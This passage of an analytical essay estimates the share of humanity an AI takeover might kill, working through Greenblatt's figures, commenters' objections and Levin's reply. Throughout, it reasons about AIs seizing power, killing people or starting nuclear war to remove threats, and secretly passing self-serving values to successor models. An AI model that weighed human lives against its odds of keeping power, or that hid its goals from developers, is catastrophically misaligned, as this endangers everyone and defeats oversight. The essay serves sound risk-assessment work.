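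If the conditions certainly hold and the two motives are independent, the chance that the AIs have at least one of them is

$$1 - (0.65 \times 0.25) \approx 0.84,$$

almost exactly the 85% in the original post. But neither assumption is safe. Greenblatt put no number on his conditions, and he agreed that the two motives are correlated. If he learned that humans, on reflection, wouldn't care about rescuing other humans, he would think both that fewer buyers exist and that AIs are less likely to be kind. The more often the motives occur together, the less the second adds to the first. The table shows the chance of at least one motive, assuming that trade gives the AIs no reason to spare people when the conditions fail.

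| Chance that the conditions hold | Motives independent | Motives overlap completely |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84% | 75% |
| 80% | 74% | 60% |
| 50% | 59% | 38% |

So 84% is close to the highest figure consistent with these two numbers. If small motivations still fail 15% of the time, Greenblatt's revised guess that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity in 35% of takeovers implies a figure of about 76%. If the figure were 59%, the AIs would spare people in only about half of takeovers.

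The commenter on the Redwood Research blog who described the point-scoring AI shared many of Greenblatt's intuitions but put all the motives together at 10–15% at most. They gave 1% to preferences from training, 1% to trade with humans on other branches and 5–10% to aliens, which adds up to slightly less than their total. They thought developers who could make an AI care about humans in a lasting way would have prevented the takeover. If an AI that took over did have some concern for humans, they expected the AI to fill its computers with crude simulated people praising its work around the clock.

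The last part is a fair worry, and nearly the same as Soares's. The first part is weaker, because a motive to which an AI would devote only a ten-billionth of its resources is far too weak to stop it from seizing power. A takeover would therefore be strong evidence that the AI didn't care much about humans, but hardly any evidence that it didn't care about them at all.

The disagreement about aliens is harder to settle. The commenter thinks the argument works only if a non-negligible share of aliens would be sad that humans in particular were gone, and a trillion happy beings elsewhere wouldn't make up for the loss. Greenblatt thinks it works even if only a few rich aliens would feel that way.

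## Killing during the takeover, and how the total is reached

An AI with a small motivation to keep humans alive might build shelters for them before its industry boils the oceans. Greenblatt doesn't expect that motivation to save many people while the AI is still fighting for power. Building shelters would delay the AI only slightly, but sparing its opponents could make it lose the fight and get nothing.

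If killing most people would raise an AI's chance of winning from 98% to 98.1%, sparing them would mean giving up about a thousandth of its expected gains. That is a million times the limit for an AI willing to give up only a billionth to keep people alive. In an earlier LessWrong thread, one commenter found it plausible that killing a large fraction of humanity would improve an AI's odds by more than this. Greenblatt thinks a strong motivation to spare people could still prevent many of the deaths, for example if human survival were one of the AI's main aims.

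The prospect of trade may not help much either. Greenblatt acknowledged that his argument about AIs working out trades in time is "messier" if the best ways to take over involve killing people.

### What makes a takeover more or less deadly

In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt says that the takeover itself could kill most people or almost nobody. He expects more deaths if the AIs are weaker, because a weaker AI would be less confident of winning while its opponents were alive. An AI might also gain only partial control, then exterminate most people because they still posed a small threat to it.

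The alternative is to watch everybody, which might be beyond an AI that had only just taken over. A LessWrong commenter imagined one that could process 10<sup>16</sup> tokens (fragments of words) in six months, or about 259,200 minutes. Divided among eight billion people, that comes to

$$\frac{10^{16}}{8 \times 10^{9} \times 259{,}200} \approx 5$$

tokens per person per minute, which is very little for detecting a conspiracy. The commenter wondered whether the AI could get away with watching only the top 10% of people, which would give it about 50 tokens a minute for each of them. The problem would shrink as the AI built more computers, so the temptation to kill is probably strongest in the first months.

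Failed takeover attempts could also kill many people. Greenblatt expects more such deaths if there are many rogue AIs in different situations, since mass death only has to be useful to one of them. If ten AIs each had an independent 5% chance of being in a situation where mass death was useful, the chance that at least one was in such a situation would be about 40%. He points out that measures that don't prevent a takeover in the long run could still save lives by stopping some of the earlier attempts.

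But an AI may want to keep human allies for a while. It might need people for physical work that its robots can't yet do, and an attempt at mass killing could fail and turn everybody against it. Some takeovers might involve no violence, or none until very late. In an August 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Greenblatt described AIs inside an AI company secretly giving the next model values that suit them. Those values could then pass from each model to the next until people had deployed the AIs widely enough for them to take over.

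Greenblatt guesses that, if industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, the takeover itself kills around 25% of people in expectation and has a 5% chance of killing everyone. Extinction accounts for 5 of the 25 percentage points, so in the other 95% of cases the takeover kills about 21% of people on average.

### The comparison with coups

Greenblatt was "moderately persuaded" by the argument that human coups typically kill a much smaller fraction of a country's people. Several LessWrong readers objected that coup leaders kill few people because they want a population to rule, while an AI with enough robots would not need one. Greenblatt replied that rulers of countries whose wealth is mostly minerals also need very few of their citizens. Another commenter answered that even these rulers have to sell their minerals, and mass murder would bring sanctions. An AI taking over the whole world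 would not depend on foreign buyers.

The objection seems right but incomplete, and Greenblatt accepted that indiscriminate killing might help an AI in a way it doesn't help a human coup leader. But coup leaders also avoid bloodshed because it provokes resistance from people who might otherwise have stayed at home, and that reason would apply to an AI too.

One critic thought that if all or nearly all people died, by far the most plausible way was that the AI would kill them during the takeover. The critic argued that an AI only slightly smarter than humanity as a whole would face threats from missiles, sabotage and rival AIs, and that killing everyone would remove all of them at once. The critic could imagine an AI leaving people alive only if it had become enormously powerful very quickly, and thought Greenblatt was among those who find such a sudden jump least plausible.

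Greenblatt answered that an AI could build power slowly instead. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the AIs kill people at the end, when it makes almost no difference to their chances of taking over. Killing large numbers of people earlier would only have made the outcome less predictable and risked a stronger human response. He also asked how much an AI would gain by killing 90% of people instead of 30%. The rapid progress he now expects may strengthen the case for waiting, because an AI that waited could soon be much harder to resist. In the 2026 interview, his median expectation was that AIs able to match the best human AI researchers would produce four or five years' worth of AI progress in one year.

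This is a good argument against killing early. It is less reassuring about the end of the takeover, because an AI with only a small motivation to spare people would do so only if killing them gained it almost nothing. If their deaths raised its chance of keeping power by one in a million, that gain would outweigh a motivation of one billionth by a factor of a thousand. *AI 2027* supports Greenblatt's view that an AI can win without mass killing, but an AI that has nearly won might still kill people to remove a tiny remaining risk. Whether it does so depends on how easily it can make them harmless in some other way.

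### How many people would a nuclear war kill?

Another reader expected more deaths than Greenblatt because an AI could use existing nuclear weapons to destroy most human opposition. The AI would need enough robots, power and factories to survive the war and rebuild. But if several AIs were competing, each might accept a risky plan to act before the others.

Greenblatt replied that a large nuclear war would probably kill well under half of humanity, and guessed less than 25%. He thought the explosions would probably kill fewer than a billion people and saw no strong argument that the nuclear winter afterwards (the cooling caused by soot from burning cities) would kill far more. The reader asked a chatbot, got roughly the same answer as Greenblatt's, and conceded that their own information was probably out of date.

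They may have conceded too soon. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* discusses a 2022 model of the world's food supply in which famine can kill more people than the war itself. When the model simulates a war between Russia and the United States and its allies, the attacks kill 360 million people, which fits Greenblatt's guess of fewer than a billion. By the end of the second year, however, about 5.3 billion of the 6.7 billion people in the model (about 80%) have too little food to survive. A war between India and Pakistan leaves between 255 million and 2.5 billion people without enough food to survive, depending on the number and size of the weapons.

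The model assumes that international food trade stops completely and that people adapt very little. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* also describes research by Rivers and colleagues (2024), who assumed continued trade and rapid, large-scale adaptation and concluded that the world could prevent many, potentially all, of the famine deaths. The amount of soot that would reach the upper atmosphere is also uncertain. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) identifies the fires, their emissions and people's responses as especially uncertain, and warns that the uncertainty accumulates from one step to the next. Scientists remain divided about the climate effects, as Ross (2025) reports in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*.

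Greenblatt's guess is therefore possible but near the optimistic end for a large war. He noted that the winter would come while AI was advancing very quickly, and said the effect of this on the number of deaths was unclear. An AI firmly in control could feed the survivors with a very small share of its resources, so even a slight motivation to save them might be enough. The AI in the reader's scenario, which has started a war with barely enough robots to rebuild, would struggle to feed billions of people and might prefer not to.

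### AIs that want people dead

The last cause of death in Greenblatt's estimate is an AI with a specific desire to kill people, or to change them so drastically that he counts it as killing. He guesses that this adds an 8% chance of many deaths, including a 4% chance of extinction.

Such a desire might come from training. Humans are prominent in the data and tasks developers use to train AIs, so an AI could end up with strange preferences about them. Somebody else might pay the AI to harm people, or the AI might threaten to harm them to extract something from a party that cares about them. Greenblatt thinks carrying out such threats would probably lead to fates worse than death.

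Greenblatt thinks all this is unlikely because it's unclear why anyone would care about killing one particular group of powerless humans. He also expects that an AI that reflected on its preferences would end up with less specific ones than wanting to do things to the people who happen to be alive now.

Reflection seems less likely to remove a wish to keep those people alive than a wish to kill them, because a general principle of respecting the wishes of whoever already exists would protect them without singling them out. It's harder to think of a general principle that requires killing them, unless the AI has another use for their atoms, which Greenblatt has already counted under industrial expansion.

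A commenter suggested a less sinister version, in which an AI that acts on small preferences might have a small preference for making Earth beautiful, curing cancer or maximising obedience to the law, and satisfy it in a way that kills everyone. Greenblatt said he didn't dismiss this, but that an AI could keep people alive with few resources while doing something else with the planet. His reply addresses an AI that wants to redesign the landscape, but not one that would eliminate cancer by killing everyone who could get it.

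### Adding up the deaths

Greenblatt's post gives the totals without showing every step, but his other figures come close to reproducing them. Industrial expansion causes extinction in 15% of takeovers, and a desire to kill humans does so in 4%. The takeover itself adds 5% of the 85% of cases in which industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction:

$$0.15 + 0.04 + (0.05 \times 0.85) \approx 0.23$$

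Greenblatt rounds this to 25%. Adding the first two figures assumes their causes never overlap, but treating all the causes as independent gives 22.5%, which is hardly different.

In the 75% of takeovers that humanity survives, he estimates that around 35% of people die. The expected share of people killed is therefore

$$0.25 + (0.75 \times 0.35) \approx 0.51,$$

or around 50%. He doesn't explain the 35% either, but it is about what his separate guesses imply. The last column of the table shows the average share of people each cause kills when it doesn't cause extinction. It assumes that "many deaths" means about 70% of people, as it seems to for industrial expansion.

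| Cause | Chance of extinction | Average share killed otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | about 16% |
| A desire to kill humans | 4% | about 3% |
| The takeover itself | about 4% | about 21% |
| All causes | about 23% | about 36% |

The bottom figure in the last column is lower than the sum of the others because nobody can die twice.

Changing the chance that the AI has a small motivation to keep humans alive has a far greater effect than changing the danger of the takeover. Critics say Greenblatt underestimates the killing during a takeover. Doubling both of his figures for it, to 50% expected deaths and a 10% chance of extinction, raises the total chance of extinction only from 23% to about 28%, although it raises total expected deaths to about 67%.

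Now leave those figures alone and replace his 85% chance of a small motivation with 15%, the top of the range that a commenter on the Redwood Research blog proposed. The chance that the AIs spare people during the industrial expansion falls from about 72% to

$$0.15 \times 0.85 \approx 0.13.$$

If everyone dies whenever the AIs have no motivation to spare people, extinction becomes about 86% likely and expected deaths rise to about 90% of people. Someone who changed only this guess and accepted the rest of Greenblatt's reasoning could end up much closer to Yudkowsky and Soares's view than to his.

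Greenblatt later made a smaller revision of his own, to a 35% chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity and a 25% chance of something like extinction. He didn't make clear whether the 25% covered industrial expansion alone or every cause.

If it refers to industrial expansion alone, the other causes bring the total chance of extinction to about 33%. If it covers every cause, his total hasn't changed since the original post. The first reading fits better with his remark that he had become a bit less optimistic. Expected deaths are roughly 55–57% on either reading if the other guesses stay the same.

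### Levin's almost all-or-nothing estimate

Greenblatt's figures allow a substantial probability that a takeover kills a large part of humanity and spares the rest. In a 2026 reply, Levin argues that such outcomes are unlikely, partly because he expects people to fight back.

Levin also argues that a society's defences tend to hold until they suddenly fail. Hospitals and drug factories greatly reduce deaths in a pandemic, but if they are overwhelmed, deaths can jump more than tenfold. An army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy, but if it loses, massacres may follow. He expects something similar with a hostile superintelligence, which humans would either detect and defeat early or be unable to stop.

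Levin compares this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, and of those that kill anyone, about half kill everyone on board. Few kill around 35% or 50% of the passengers, because only a narrow range of speeds and angles produces forces that kill about half of them. He thinks that only a narrow range of abilities and intentions would likewise lead an AI to kill about half of humanity, especially since a superintelligence could become capable of killing everyone many times over.

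The comparison with passengers in a crash fits an AI that is trying to kill everyone better than one that kills people incidentally. Unlike passengers in the same small cabin, people are spread across a planet with very different climates, food supplies and defences. In the famine models, a single disaster could kill anywhere from a few per cent of humanity to most of it. But the survivors would stay alive only if the AI had no reason to kill them, and Levin doubts that this would be the case.

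He gives a 29% chance of extinction or of an AI keeping a tiny fraction of people in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. He then says that expected deaths given a takeover are around 89%. The figures fit if he treats the 63% as cases where no takeover happens and assumes that about half of people die in the middle group:

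$$\frac{29 + (8 \times 0.5)}{29 + 8} = \frac{33}{37} \approx 0.89$$

This excludes takeovers that kill hardly anyone, one of the possibilities Greenblatt takes most seriously. If ten of the 63 percentage points were takeovers of this kind, expected deaths would fall to 33 out of 47, or about 70%. Much of the gap between Levin and Greenblatt may therefore come from what they count as a takeover, though Levin's figures still imply a much higher chance of extinction or near-extinction after a takeover than Greenblatt's do.

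### The chance of dying in a takeover by 2040

Levin's figures imply a 37% chance of takeover. When Patel asked Greenblatt in August 2026 for the chance of something we would recognise as a takeover by 2040, he answered, "Maybe around 35 or 40%?" Multiplying this by the conditional figures in his original post gives a 9–10% chance that AI takes over by 2040 and humans go extinct as a result, and an expected 17.5–20% of people killed. Under the gloomier reading of his later revision, the chance of extinction would be about 12–13% and the expected share killed about 20–23%.

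Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's board, puts the chance of an AI takeover next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026). If Greenblatt's original figures applied to such an early takeover, they would imply a 2.5% chance of extinction and expected deaths of 5% of humanity from a takeover next year alone. An early takeover might well be deadlier than that, since Greenblatt expects weaker AIs to kill more people.

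Greenblatt didn't do this multiplication himself. He published the conditional figures in September 2025 and gave the chance of takeover about a year later, in answer to a question that didn't use the post's narrow definition. The products are therefore only a rough guide to what he believes now.
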